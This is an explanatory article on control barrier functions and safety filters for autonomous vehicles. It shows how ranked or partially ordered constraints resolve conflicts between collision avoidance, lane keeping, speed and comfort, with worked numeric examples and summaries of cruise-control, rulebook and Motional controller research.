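# Prioritised control barrier functions in autonomous driving: how ranked constraints settle conflicts between safety and comfort

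## How a safety filter works and why its constraints conflict

A control barrier function (CBF) is a function of a machine's state that stays at or above zero as long as the machine meets a safety requirement. For a car, the state includes position, heading and speed, and the requirement might be to keep clear of an obstacle. A controller built on a CBF limits how fast the function may fall towards zero, which turns a requirement about where the car may be into a limit on the commands the controller may send at each instant. Engineers usually put this limit in a safety filter, which sits between the source of the proposed command, known as the nominal command, and the steering, engine and brakes. The source may be a planner, a human driver or a neural network. The filter lets a safe command through unchanged and changes an unsafe one as little as possible.

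Sometimes no command meets all the requirements placed on a car. Suppose a car approaches a parked vehicle that juts into its lane. The car's centre may stray up to 1 metre either side of the lane's centre line, but must stay 2.5 metres from the parked vehicle, which stands 1 metre to the right of that line. To pass, the car must move at least 1.5 metres to the left, which is half a metre more than the lane rule allows. It can obey both rules only by stopping, which breaks any rule on minimum speed. A rule that keeps the car near the centre line also conflicts with passing. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues, 2021) describes a controller designed for such scenes at the driverless-car company Motional. In its opening example, a pedestrian walks into the lane, and the car cannot avoid a collision, stay in its lane and keep above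 the minimum speed all at once.

Human drivers resolve conflicts between rules by ranking them. For example, they will cross a lane line to avoid hitting someone. Prioritised control barrier functions give a controller a similar ranking, so that it relaxes lane centring or a preferred speed before it relaxes collision avoidance.

### From a safety requirement to a limit on the command

The theory starts from a model of how the car moves:

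x′ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state, a list of numbers that describes the car at one moment, x′ is its rate of change, and u is the command. The function f describes how the state changes when the command is zero, and g describes how the command alters that change. Control theorists call such a model control-affine because the command enters only as a multiplier of g, so doubling the command doubles its effect. Both f and g can be nonlinear in x.

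In *Differentiable Control Barrier Functions for Vision-based End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2022) measure the car's position relative to the road instead of on a map. Their state includes the distance s travelled along the lane, the lateral offset d from the lane's centre line, the heading error μ relative to the road, the speed v and the steering angle δ. The filter's commands are the acceleration and the steering rate. The lateral offset changes at the rate d′ = v sin(μ + β), where β is a small angle that depends on δ.

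A safety filter represents a safety requirement as a function b(x) that is non-negative exactly when the requirement holds. The states with b(x) ≥ 0 form the safe set. The aim is forward invariance, which means that a car that starts in the safe set never leaves it. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, trace the mathematics to the 1940s, when Nagumo proved that a set is invariant if and only if b is not falling anywhere on the set's boundary. Nagumo's theorem covers only the boundary, where it may be too late to start braking. Some later methods required b never to fall anywhere in the set, which is far too strict because the car could never move closer to an obstacle.

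The modern definition sits between the two. It lets b fall, but more and more slowly as b approaches zero:

L_f b(x) + L_g b(x)·u + α(b(x)) ≥ 0

This is the barrier condition. The first two terms add up to the rate of change of b. L_f b comes from the drift f, and L_g b·u comes from the command u. (L stands for Lie derivative, the rate of change of a function along a given flow.) The function α is strictly increasing, with α(0) = 0, and α(b) is often a positive constant times b.

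For a speed limit, let b = v_max − v and let the command be the acceleration a, so that b changes at the rate −a. With α(b) = 0.5b, the barrier condition becomes a ≤ 0.5(v_max − v). A car travelling 2 metres per second below the limit may accelerate at up to 1 m/s². At the limit it may not accelerate at all, and if it is 1 metre per second too fast it must decelerate at 0.5 m/s² or more. Sensor noise and modelling errors will sometimes push a real car just outside its safe set, and Ames and colleagues point out that the barrier condition then drives the state back towards it.

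The main theorem is that if b is a CBF whose gradient does not vanish on the boundary of the safe set, any sufficiently smooth controller that satisfies the barrier condition keeps the system in that set. Conversely, if the safe set is closed and bounded and some controller can keep the system inside it, then b is a CBF on that set, so the condition does not exclude any such set.

For the ranking methods, the useful fact about the barrier condition is its shape. At any one moment the state is fixed, so L_f b, L_g b and α(b) are just numbers, and the condition reads

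A·u ≥ c, with A = L_g b and c = −L_f b − α(b).

With two commands, such as steering and acceleration, the constraint's boundary is a straight line across the plane of possible commands. All the commands on one side of the line, a half-space, are allowed. The vector A is perpendicular to the line and points into the allowed side, and changing the command in that direction does the most to satisfy the constraint. The boundary is straight in the space of commands even when the barrier is a strongly curved function of the car's position.

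The construction fails where A is zero, because no command then has an immediate effect on b. Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022), in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*, show how easily this happens with an inverted pendulum whose angle and angular velocity must stay inside an ellipse. If the ellipse is upright, the torque at the base has no immediate effect on b whenever the pendulum is momentarily still, and at the edge of the permitted angle the remaining terms fail the strict form of the condition used in the paper. The function is therefore not a CBF, although it looks like a sensible safety requirement. Adding a term that multiplies angle and velocity tilts the ellipse slightly and makes the function a CBF. A CBF is valid only if, at every state in the safe set, some available command meets the barrier condition, so actuator limits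 such as weak brakes can disqualify a function that would otherwise be valid. Garg, Usevitch and colleagues (2023), in *Advances in the Theory of Control Barrier Functions*, list the search for valid CBFs among the main difficulties of the field.

### The smallest correction

Many commands may satisfy the barrier conditions, and the filter has to pick one. The standard choice is the command closest to the nominal one:

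minimise ‖u − u_nom‖² subject to A_i·u ≥ c_i for every constraint i

This is a quadratic program, an optimisation with a quadratic objective and linear constraints. A car's computer can solve a small one many times a second. Engineers often add the actuator limits as further linear constraints.

With a single barrier and no actuator limits there is no need for a solver, because the answer has a formula:

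u = u_nom + [max(0, c − A·u_nom) / ‖A‖²] A

If the nominal command satisfies the constraint, the maximum is zero and the filter leaves the command unchanged. Otherwise, the filter moves the command along the normal A just far enough to reach the edge of the half-space. In the speed-limit example, if a planner requests 2 m/s² when the constraint allows at most 1 m/s², the filter reduces the request to 1 m/s². It doesn't change the steering request, because the normal has no steering component.

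The guarantee depends on how accurately the filter knows the state. Xiao, Wang and colleagues put a filter of this type behind a neural network that drove from camera images, and used training to set how strict the barrier conditions were. In obstacle-avoidance tests in VISTA, a simulator built from recordings of real driving, the car crashed in 53% of runs without the barrier layer and 28% with it. When the researchers replaced the network's position estimates with the true positions, crashes fell to 3%. They attribute most of the failures to errors in estimating position from the camera, and suspect that the last 3% came from a mismatch between the model and the simulated car and from the gaps between control steps. Alan and colleagues had a related problem with a full-size truck, where braking behaviour missing from their model led to safety violations until they added a margin for it.

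Another weakness is that the quadratic program optimises only for the present instant. Garg and colleagues describe the resulting commands as pointwise optimal, or myopic. A command can be the smallest possible correction now and still leave the car, two seconds later, in a state where no command satisfies all the constraints.

### When the steering acts late

The speed limit was an easy case because acceleration changes speed directly. Lateral offset d is harder because its first derivative, v sin(μ + β), contains no command. The second derivative brings in the rate of change of the steering angle, which is a command, along with the acceleration. A constraint's relative degree is the number of differentiations needed before a command appears. It is one for speed and two for lateral offset. In the 2021 Motional controller, the commands are jerk (the rate of change of acceleration) and steering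 acceleration, which raises both numbers by one. Designers accept the extra algebra because smooth commands make the ride comfortable, and because an engine cannot deliver a sudden jump in speed anyway.

A constraint of relative degree two gives L_g b = 0 everywhere, so the ordinary barrier condition is useless for it. High-order CBFs get around this by building a second function out of the first. Start with ψ₀ = b. Then define

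ψ₁ = ψ₀′ + α₁(ψ₀)

and impose the barrier condition on ψ₁:

ψ₁′ + α₂(ψ₁) ≥ 0

The command appears in ψ₁′, so the condition again limits the command to a half-space. If ψ₁ stays non-negative, b satisfies its own barrier condition and stays non-negative too. The same step repeats for higher relative degrees. Exponential CBFs, which Ames and colleagues describe, are the special case in which each α multiplies its argument by a constant.

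For the left edge of the lane, let b = ℓ − d, where ℓ is the largest offset allowed and d is positive to the left. With constants p₁ and p₂ as the multipliers, the condition works out as

d″ ≤ p₁p₂(ℓ − d) − (p₁ + p₂)d′

where d′ is the sideways speed and d″ the sideways acceleration. Put in ℓ = 1 metre, an offset of 0.5 metres, a leftward drift of 0.4 m/s and both constants equal to 1. The right-hand side is 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3, so the car must already be accelerating back to the right by at least 0.3 m/s², with half a metre to spare.

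The guarantee now holds only if the car starts with both b and ψ₁ non-negative, so being inside the lane is not enough. In the example, ψ₁ is 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, which meets the condition. If the drift were 0.6 m/s, ψ₁ would be −0.1 and the theorem would not apply, even though the car was well inside its lane. Setting both constants to 2 brings that state back under the theorem, but it also lets the car run closer to the edge before a harder correction. The choice of constants therefore matters, and Xiao, Wang and colleagues had their network set them from the camera image.

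### The barriers of a driving hierarchy

*PoSafeNet* (Wong, Xiao and Rus, 2026), a neural-network controller for robots and cars, uses a hierarchy with four levels and seven barriers. This hierarchy covers most of what the parked-vehicle scene needs.

| Level, highest first | Barriers | Relative degree | Commands that act on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | (s − s₀)² + (d − d₀)² − R² | 2 | steering and acceleration |
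| Lane | ℓ − d and ℓ + d | 2 | mainly steering |
| Speed | v_max − v and v − v_min | 1 | acceleration |
| Centring | τ − d and τ + d | 2 | mainly steering |

In the obstacle barrier, s₀ and d₀ give the obstacle's position in road coordinates, and R is the radius of a disc around it that the car's centre must not enter. Rectangles fit real vehicles more closely but make poor barriers. Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues count 64 combinations of corners and edges that could determine the distance between two rectangles, and the resulting function cannot be differentiated at some points. Discs avoid this problem, but a single disc large enough to cover a long vehicle also covers a lot of empty road.

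The lane barriers keep the offset between −ℓ and ℓ. The centring barriers have the same form but use a tolerance τ, which must be smaller than ℓ to restrict the offset further. Wong and colleagues treat centring and speed as preferences, to be satisfied when they don't interfere with lane keeping or obstacle avoidance.

The obstacle barrier couples steering and braking. On a straight road, the acceleration terms in its second derivative are 2(s − s₀)s″ + 2(d − d₀)d″. If the two commands were sideways and forward acceleration, the normal would be twice the vector (d − d₀, s − s₀), which points from the obstacle's centre to the car. Far behind the obstacle, this vector points almost straight back and braking helps most, while alongside the obstacle steering helps most. When the car is as far behind the obstacle as it is to the left of it, a unit of leftward steering and a unit of braking help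 equally. Directly behind the centre of the disc, steering has no immediate effect, so a filter with only this constraint will brake rather than steer around the obstacle. Xiao, Wang and colleagues shift their discs to one side or the other of the obstacle's centre, partly to keep the car from getting stuck like this.

### Ranking the constraints

A ranking is a total order when, for any two different constraints, one outranks the other. A partial order, or poset (partially ordered set), may leave some pairs unranked, and the constraints in such a pair are called incomparable. Rankings carry over in both kinds of order, so if the obstacle outranks the lane and the lane outranks speed, the obstacle also outranks speed.

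The left and right lane boundaries, for example, both rank below the obstacle, but there is no good reason to treat crossing one as always worse than crossing the other. Wong and colleagues argue that forcing such pairs into a total order builds an arbitrary preference into the controller. A designer may well want to rank the two sides on a road with oncoming traffic, and a partial order allows that too.

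Xiao, Mehdipour and colleagues sort rules into classes of equal priority and then put the classes in a total order. When two possible trajectories break rules in the same class, their method compares the sizes of the violations and prefers the trajectory whose worst violation is smaller. Rules of equal priority can therefore still be weighed against each other. If a partial order instead leaves two constraints unranked, it provides no way to compare their violations, and something else has to decide between them.

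One way to break a tie between unranked constraints is to pick a linear extension, a full ranking that agrees with every comparison in the partial order. With only an obstacle and two lane boundaries, the two linear extensions, from lowest priority to highest, are (left, right, obstacle) and (right, left, obstacle). The four-level hierarchy has an unranked pair at each of its three lower levels: two centring barriers, two speed barriers and two lane barriers. Each pair can go in either order, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 linear extensions. Seven constraints with no ranking could go in 5,040 different orders, so the hierarchy rules out all but 8 of them. The count grows quickly when a level has more members. Three unranked obstacles at the top would multiply it by six.

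The simplest useful ranking has two levels, hard constraints and soft ones. *Correctness Guarantees for the Composition of Lane Keeping and Adaptive Cruise Control* (Xu, Grizzle and colleagues, 2016) uses this ranking so that the controller relaxes performance goals when they conflict with safety. Controllers usually relax a goal through a slack variable, which measures how far the goal has been relaxed.

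### A conflict in numbers

Each barrier condition allows a half-space of commands, and a filter with several barriers needs a command that lies in all of them. If no such command exists, the quadratic program is infeasible and returns no command. *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (2026) notes that, with several safety requirements and actuator limits, the program may have a solution in only part of the state space.

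Constraints that push in opposite directions do not always conflict. The left lane boundary sets an upper limit on sideways acceleration, and the right boundary sets a lower limit. If both use the same constants p₁ and p₂, the upper limit exceeds the lower by 2ℓp₁p₂ whatever the car's position or drift, so some sideways acceleration always satisfies both, provided the car can produce it. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (2025) proves a general result of this kind for upper and lower bounds on the same quantities. It also notes that having a solution at every state does not by itself make a program a safe controller, because the solution must vary smoothly enough from one state to the next for the invariance theorem to apply.

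Trouble comes when constraints on different quantities meet, as they do behind the parked vehicle. The three-constraint example strips that scene down to two commands in arbitrary units. The lateral command is u₁, positive to the left, and the acceleration is u₂. The planner wants neither, so the nominal command is (0, 0), and the cost of any other command is its squared distance from there, u₁² + u₂². The constraints are:

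- Obstacle: u₁ − u₂ ≥ 2
- Lane: u₁ ≤ 1
- Minimum speed: u₂ ≥ 0

The obstacle constraint has the normal (1, −1), which corresponds to a car as far behind the obstacle as it is to the left of it. Steering left and braking both help satisfy it. The lane constraint caps the leftward command because the car is nearing the left boundary. The speed constraint rules out braking because the car is already at its minimum speed, where the barrier v − v_min is zero.

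Any two of these constraints can hold together, but all three cannot. The nominal command (0, 0) satisfies the lane and speed constraints, (0, −2) satisfies the obstacle and lane constraints by braking hard, and (2, 0) satisfies the obstacle and speed constraints by steering hard. The three conflict because, if u₂ is at least 0, the obstacle constraint requires u₁ to be at least 2, while the lane constraint allows at most 1. Checking the constraints in pairs would therefore miss the conflict.

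Without the lane constraint, the best command is (2, 0). The other two constraints together force u₁ ≥ 2, so the cost is at least 4, and only (2, 0) achieves that minimum. This command breaks the lane constraint by one unit. No command has a smaller total violation, because the left-hand sides of the three constraints, u₁ − u₂ − 2 ≥ 0, 1 − u₁ ≥ 0 and u₂ ≥ 0, always add up to −1. Adding steering and braking violations together makes sense here only because the units are arbitrary, and on a real car their relative weights would be debatable. The ranking determines which constraint is violated.

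## Two levels: hard safety limits and soft goals in cruise control and lane keeping

Adaptive cruise control holds the speed the driver has set, and slows the car to keep a safe distance when it catches up with slower traffic. The two goals conflict whenever the set speed is higher than the speed of the car in front. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs with Application to Adaptive Cruise Control* (Ames, Grizzle and Tabuada, 2014) puts both goals into one quadratic program. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (Ames, Xu and colleagues, 2016) extends the method to lead cars that change speed and to lane keeping. In both cruise control and lane keeping, safety is a hard constraint and performance is a soft one. An alternative from the same period, by Romdlony and Jayawardhana, merges safety and performance into a single control law, but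 it works only where the car can achieve both.

### Headway first, speed second

The 2016 paper takes its safe distance from a rule of thumb: the gap in metres should be at least half the speedometer reading in km/h. That comes to 1.8 seconds of travel, so if D is the gap and v the car's speed in metres per second, the barrier is

h = D − 1.8v

At 22 m/s, or 79 km/h, the car must keep 39.6 metres back. If the lead car's speed is v_l and the command is the acceleration a, then h changes at the rate v_l − v − 1.8a. With α(h) = γh, the barrier condition becomes

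a ≤ (v_l − v + γh) / 1.8

Take γ = 1 and a lead car travelling at 10 m/s. A car doing 22 m/s may still accelerate when it is 60 metres behind. At 45 metres it must brake at 3.7 m/s² or more. (The 2016 paper mostly uses a reciprocal barrier, which grows to infinity at the edge of the safe set. In its simulations the form given here produced smoother commands.)

The set speed v_d enters through a control Lyapunov function, which measures how far the car is from a goal. Such a function is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere, and in every state some command makes it shrink at a rate of at least c times its current value. For cruise control the function is V = (v − v_d)², and the control Lyapunov condition is

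V′ + cV ≤ 0

Since V′ = 2(v − v_d)a, this condition is also linear in the command and allows a half-space. Behind a slow car, the two half-spaces may not overlap. Ames and colleagues therefore add a slack δ to the speed condition only:

minimise a² + pδ² subject to V′ + cV ≤ δ and the barrier condition

In their simulation, the car starts at 18 m/s, 150 metres behind a lead car doing 10 m/s, with a set speed of 22 m/s, c = 10 and p = 100. Without slack, the speed condition would require an initial acceleration of 20 m/s², about twice the acceleration due to gravity. Later, when the car has settled behind the lead car at 10 m/s, V is 144 and the slack is 1,440. The penalty for this slack is huge, but no value of p could make the car drive closer, because the headway condition has no slack. p only affects how quickly the car approaches its set speed when the headway condition allows it to.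 The same program covers free driving, catching up and following, with no code to switch between modes.

### Comfort as a hidden hard limit

The simulated car kept its headway but accelerated and braked harder than is comfortable. Ames and colleagues therefore limited acceleration and braking to a quarter of gravitational acceleration, about 2.45 m/s², by putting a fixed bound on the wheel force. In the program, this bound has the same form as an actuator limit, although the brakes can produce far more force.

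A fixed comfort bound on braking has no slack, so the filter can never exceed it, even to avoid a crash. Suppose the car is doing 22 m/s, 39.6 metres behind a car doing 10 m/s. The barrier condition requires it to brake at 6.7 m/s². Good brakes on a dry road can manage that, but a comfort bound of 2.45 m/s² forbids it, so the filter's optimisation problem has no solution. An engineer who caps the command at the bound unintentionally gives comfort priority over collision avoidance. The gap then shrinks to about 10 metres before the speeds match, and if the lead car also brakes at 2.45 m/s², the cars collide after about 3.3 seconds.

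Xu and colleagues show formally that the plain headway function is not a valid control barrier function when braking is limited for comfort. They also note that almost all cars with adaptive cruise control have a warning or a separate emergency braking system for when comfortable braking cannot keep the required headway. In these cars, a system outside the cruise controller has to put safety back above comfort.

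The 2016 paper avoids the problem by building the comfort limit into the barrier. The revised barrier assumes that the lead car brakes as hard as it can and the following car brakes comfortably in response. It is based on the gap needed now to maintain the 1.8-second headway until the car stops. With the following car at 22 m/s, the lead car at 10 m/s, and both limited to braking at a quarter of gravity, that gap is 82 metres, compared with 39.6 metres under the headway rule alone. A simpler, more cautious formula in the paper gives 118 metres. In simulation, the car with the revised barrier began braking earlier and satisfied both the headway rule and the comfort limit.

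The drawback is a longer gap, and Xu and colleagues warn that too long a gap encourages other drivers to cut in. A driver who cuts in 50 metres ahead immediately puts the following car outside its safe set, and the fixed bound on braking again takes precedence over the headway.

Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026), in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*, deal with a car or other machine that is already too close. By grace they mean a second layer of safety, not a smooth ride. Their barrier h_g is zero at a preferred distance and −1 at the point of collision, and the controller must satisfy

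h_g′ ≥ −γh_g / (1 + h_g)

Halfway between the two boundaries, h_g is −0.5 and must recover at a rate of at least γ, twice what an ordinary barrier would require. At h_g = −0.9 the required rate is 9γ, ten times the ordinary one, and it grows without limit as a collision approaches. A single inequality therefore allows violations of the preferred requirement but not of the failsafe one.

In the simulations, an object heads for a wall at 25 m/s, starting 4 metres or 1 metre away. It hit the wall in both cases with an ordinary high-order barrier, while the new barrier prevented the collision. However, the new barrier produced peak accelerations between 200 and 5,500 m/s², the lowest of which is about 20 times gravity, because the simulation did not limit the command. Shaping a failsafe into the barrier can therefore conflict with comfort, and the guarantee would not hold with a comfort bound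 or ordinary brakes.

### Running both systems together

For lane keeping, the 2016 paper lets the car's centre stray up to 0.9 metres from the middle of the lane and limits sideways acceleration to 0.3 times gravity. The barrier is the distance left before the car reaches the lane limit, minus the distance it needs to stop its sideways drift at the maximum allowed acceleration. A drift of 1 m/s takes 0.17 metres to stop. The soft goal is to follow the steering angle from a conventional lane-centring controller, and a slack variable measures how far the steering departs from that angle. In simulation on a curved road at a constant 27.7 m/s, the car stayed within both limits.

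Drivers often use lane keeping and cruise control together on motorways, and each system affects the other. The car's response to steering depends on its speed, and cornering changes its forward speed by an amount that depends on lateral velocity times yaw rate (the rate at which the car turns). Xu and colleagues handle this with a contract, under which each system is guaranteed to stay within certain limits as long as the other stays within its own. Their example uses the following terms.

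| System | Command | What it assumes | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lane keeping | Steering angle, at most 0.06 radians | Speed between 15 and 30 m/s; the road turns at no more than 0.1 radians per second | Offset within 0.9 m, lateral velocity within 1 m/s, heading error within 0.05 radians, yaw rate within 0.3 radians per second |
| Cruise control | Wheel force, at most a quarter of the car's weight | Lateral velocity times yaw rate within 0.3 m/s²; the lead car brakes at no more than a quarter of gravity | Speed between 15 and 30 m/s; a gap of 1.8 seconds plus 0.1 m |

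Each guarantee relies on the other, so the proof treats the two safe sets as one. The designers build the lane-keeping barrier so that some permitted steering angle satisfies its condition at every speed in the contract. They build the cruise-control barrier so that some permitted wheel force satisfies its condition for every permitted cornering effect. If the car starts inside both safe sets, both assumptions hold and both conditions have solutions. A controller that satisfies both conditions keeps the car in both sets, so the assumptions continue to hold.

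The hard part is finding barriers that work over the whole range. For lane keeping, Xu and colleagues had a computer search for a polynomial in offset, lateral velocity, heading error and yaw rate. The search reduces the requirements to claims that certain polynomials are never negative, which the computer can prove by writing each as a sum of squares. It then alternates between improving the steering law for the current barrier and enlarging the safe set for the current steering law. For cruise control, they reuse the comfort-limited headway barrier but allow for cornering. With their numbers, this reduces the braking available to the barrier from 2.45 m/s² to about 2.25, even with the help of air drag.

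They tested the pair in CarSim, a commercial vehicle simulator. The vehicle model had 16 degrees of freedom and was much more detailed than the equations behind the barriers. The car followed a lead car of varying speed along a curved road. It reached its set speed of 22 m/s when there was room and slowed otherwise, staying within every hard limit.

This method prevents conflicts by design instead of resolving them. One hard constraint governs steering and the other governs wheel force, so they never compete for a command. The contract also excludes situations that would create a conflict. One is a lead car slowing to 10 m/s, because the following car could not keep both its headway and its minimum speed of 15 m/s. Another is a parked vehicle that the car must leave its lane to pass.

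Xu and colleagues treat lateral comfort differently from the 2016 paper. A hard limit on lateral acceleration could have made their search for a barrier fail, so they suggest adding the limit to the steering program with a slack. The car may then exceed the comfort limit when it has to in order to stay in its lane.

### Relaxing comfort only when something goes wrong

A controller can also keep its comfort limits firm until an emergency. *Priority-Driven Safe Model Predictive Control Approach to Autonomous Driving Applications* (Prignoli, Quan and colleagues, 2025) does this with model predictive control instead of CBFs. This method plans a sequence of commands, carries out the first and then plans again. The controller plans 2 seconds ahead in 0.1-second steps and checks its constraints over 10 seconds. Collision avoidance is a hard constraint, while headway, which was hard in the earlier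 cruise controllers, is soft.

At each step the controller checks whether other road users have come closer than it predicted. If they haven't, it enforces every constraint, because a theorem guarantees that a plan will remain available. If they have, it uses a list of relaxation modes, ranked in advance by the designer, each of which specifies a set of constraints that may be relaxed. For each mode, one neural network predicts whether relaxing its constraints would make a plan possible, and another estimates how much slack each constraint needs. The controller picks the lowest-ranked mode predicted to make a plan possible, adds a margin for the network's error and computes the plan. The networks replace a slower optimisation that minimises the sum of the squared slacks.

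The researchers simulated two motorway scenarios built from recorded traffic. In the first, a car cuts across from the left lane. Relaxing the headway alone was not enough to avoid a collision, so the controller also relaxed its limit on braking. Once the danger had passed, it returned to the milder mode and restored the headway with comfortable acceleration. In the second scenario, neither mode could produce a safe plan, so the controller changed lanes to the left using a third mode, which drops the constraints on following distance and relaxes the limits on lateral acceleration and jerk.

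Both events were simulated, and the guarantee holds only if the networks' errors and the size of the surprise stay within limits. Beyond those limits, the algorithm reports failure. The controller goes somewhat beyond two levels, but it ranks sets of constraints that the designer has listed rather than individual constraints. When it relaxes headway and braking together, the optimisation adds a squared slack in metres to a squared slack in metres per second squared, without ranking one above the other.

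### Tests on real vehicles

Alan and colleagues ran the first experiment with a CBF on a full-size road vehicle, the truck whose braking lagged behind its commands. A nominal controller handled ride comfort and fuel economy, and one headway barrier could override it. The truck followed a recorded lead vehicle that braked hard from 16 m/s, and the truck's actual acceleration differed from the commanded value by up to about 4 m/s². The team tested nine settings of the extra safety margin three times each, and the truck kept its required distance with five of them. The most cautious setting roughly doubled the truck's normal following distance of 25 metres, while the best compromise added less than 5 metres.

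In *Lane-Keeping Guardian with Safety Filter* (Vörös, Li and colleagues, 2025), a driver tried to steer a custom-built electric vehicle out of a virtual lane 3.5 metres wide, at 6, 8 and 10 m/s. The filter checked the steering 200 times a second and kept the vehicle in the lane at all three speeds. Lateral acceleration stayed below 2 m/s², although the filter had no constraint on it. The vehicle sometimes slipped slightly outside the safe set, but the set was smaller than the lane, which left room for errors in the model. *Safe Lane-Keeping With Control Barrier Functions* (Vörös, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) analyses this kind of filter in more depth with simulations.

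Other teams have tested safety filters in harder conditions. In *Control Barrier Functions for Shared Control and Vehicle Safety*, Dallas, Talbot and colleagues (2025) used CBFs to share control with a driver near the limits of a car's handling, and tested them on a figure-of-eight course. In *Experimental Deployment of a Reinforcement Learning Automated Vehicle Controller*, Gunter, Bunting and colleagues (2025) placed a CBF over a controller trained by trial and error. *Context-Conditioned Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering* (2026) describes a test in which a professional driver tried to force a full-size electric car out of a corridor. Near the edge, the filter often reversed the driver's steering instead of only reducing it. This filter uses reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a safe manoeuvre still exists, rather than a classic CBF.

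The truck and the lane-keeping vehicle each had two levels, with one barrier taking priority over whatever the nominal controller or driver requested. Their success is evidence that a safety filter can work on a real vehicle despite lag and modelling errors. Neither test ranked one barrier above another, so they provide no evidence about whether a longer ranking would work on the road.

### No ranking among the soft constraints

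Two levels are enough for cruise control because it has only one soft goal, but the three-constraint example has two. If the obstacle constraint is hard and the lane and minimum-speed constraints each have a slack with the same large penalty, the optimal command is close to (1.5, −0.5), which violates both soft constraints by half a unit. A designer who would rather cross the lane line than slow down wants (2, 0), and one with the opposite preference wants (1, −1). A hard level and a soft level with equal penalties can't express either preference.

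Making the lane constraint hard as well produces (1, −1), but then no control input is feasible when the obstacle and lane constraints conflict, for instance when the car can no longer brake in time and has to swerve. Unequal penalties, perhaps in widely spaced tiers, can favour one soft constraint over another, but they weigh violations against each other instead of ranking them strictly. A controller needs at least three ranked levels to relax the speed goal before the lane constraint, and the lane constraint before the obstacle constraint.

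## Relaxing ranked traffic rules from the bottom up: the 2021 Motional controller

A car in real traffic must obey many more than three rules. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) calls a ranked collection of such rules a rulebook. It describes software at the driverless-car company nuTonomy that ranked about 15 rules, and estimates that covering all the rules of Massachusetts or Singapore, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals, would take about 200. The controller that Xiao and colleagues developed at Motional starts from rulebooks and enforces the rules with CBFs. When the rules conflict, it relaxes them from the lowest rank upwards.

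### Rulebooks

A rule in a rulebook is a function that gives every possible outcome a violation score. An outcome is the complete motion of the car and everyone around it, and a score of zero means the car obeyed the rule throughout. If a speed-limit rule scores 0 for obeying the limit and 1 for breaking it, a car that has to break it gets the same score however fast it goes. Censi and colleagues suggest scoring the time spent above the limit instead, possibly multiplied by the largest excess. For collisions with people, they suggest the kinetic energy transferred to human bodies, so that a car that can't avoid a collision still brakes as hard as it can. A rulebook has no infeasible cases, because even catastrophic outcomes have scores.

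The priorities form a pre-order, which is like a partial order but also allows two rules to have equal rank. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, there is a higher-ranked rule that x violates less. When the ranking is total, this amounts to strict priority, where outcomes are compared on the top rule first and lower rules matter only in a tie.

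Their example with a parked vehicle has four paths. Path a ends behind the vehicle, b passes it closely inside the lane, and c and d cross the lane line to leave more room, with d longer than c. A rule against being blocked ranks highest and a preference for short paths ranks lowest. Lane keeping and clearance from the obstacle rank between these two, but neither is ranked above the other. Under this rulebook every other path is better than a, and c is better than d, but b and c are incomparable. A developer can choose between them by ranking lane keeping above clearance, which makes b best, or clearance above lane keeping, which makes c best. The researchers tried both rankings in nuTonomy's planner. The planned path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the parked vehicle when lane keeping ranked higher, and it crossed the line when clearance did.

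Adding a priority between unranked rules never reverses a strict preference that the rulebook already implies. Censi and colleagues prove the same for merging rules of equal rank into a single score, such as a weighted sum, and for adding a new rule at the bottom, though a new rule anywhere else can reverse existing preferences.

Another test showed how one priority can change the planned path. The researchers had the planner respond to two fictitious vehicles that suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane, both moving towards it. At 9.5 m/s, with braking limited to 3.5 m/s², the car needed 12.9 metres to stop. When all collisions counted alike, the planned path swerved into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to slow down before the impact. When avoiding collisions that were the car's fault took priority over avoiding those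 caused by others, the path stayed in the lane and led to a faster collision with the vehicle driving the wrong way. Censi and colleagues want regulators to set such priorities after a public debate, and they regard every priority below human safety as open for discussion.

*Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (Manas, Keser and Knoll, 2025) presents rulebooks as a way to choose the lesser evil when traffic rules conflict. Rulebooks include two more familiar schemes as special cases. According to *Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026), a weighted sum of violations corresponds to giving all rules equal rank, and strict priority corresponds to a total order.

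### Why every pair has to be comparable

Xiao and colleagues use a total order over classes of equally ranked rules (TORQ), so for any two rules, either one outranks the other or they rank equally.

The controller needs this restriction because it relaxes rules one class at a time when they conflict, and an incomplete ranking may not determine which class comes next. An incomplete ranking also makes it harder to say which trajectory is best. One can check every full ranking consistent with it, but these may give different best trajectories, as the two rankings of lane keeping and clearance did.

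Any two trajectories can be compared under a total order over classes. The better trajectory is the one whose most important violation is in a lower-priority class. If those violations are in the same class, the scores in that class determine which trajectory is better, and if the scores are equal, the comparison moves to the next class down. A trajectory satisfies the priority structure if the car could not have produced a better one from the same starting point.

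The drawback is that designers must decide how every pair of rules compares. If two rules have equal rank, the larger violation score decides. In the hierarchy that Xiao and colleagues tested, lane keeping and comfort share a class, so a lane violation of 0.3 counts as worse than a comfort violation of 0.2, although one score measures distance over the line and the other measures acceleration. PoSafeNet instead leaves such pairs unranked.

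### The offline search

The offline version of the controller knows in advance how every other road user will move. It simulates a whole drive as a series of quadratic programs, one for each short time step. A rule that the controller has relaxed gets a slack δ in its barrier condition:

L_f b(x) + L_g b(x)·u + α(b(x)) ≥ −δ, with δ ≥ 0

For barriers of higher relative degree, the slack goes in the same place in the high-order condition. Rules that the controller has not relaxed keep zero on the right-hand side. At each step the program minimises

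‖u‖² + p_e δ_e² + Σ p_i δ_i²

where the sum runs over the relaxed rules and the weights p_i are larger for higher classes. The slack δ_e belongs to a control Lyapunov condition, like the one for the set speed in cruise control, that draws the car towards the lane centre and a desired speed.

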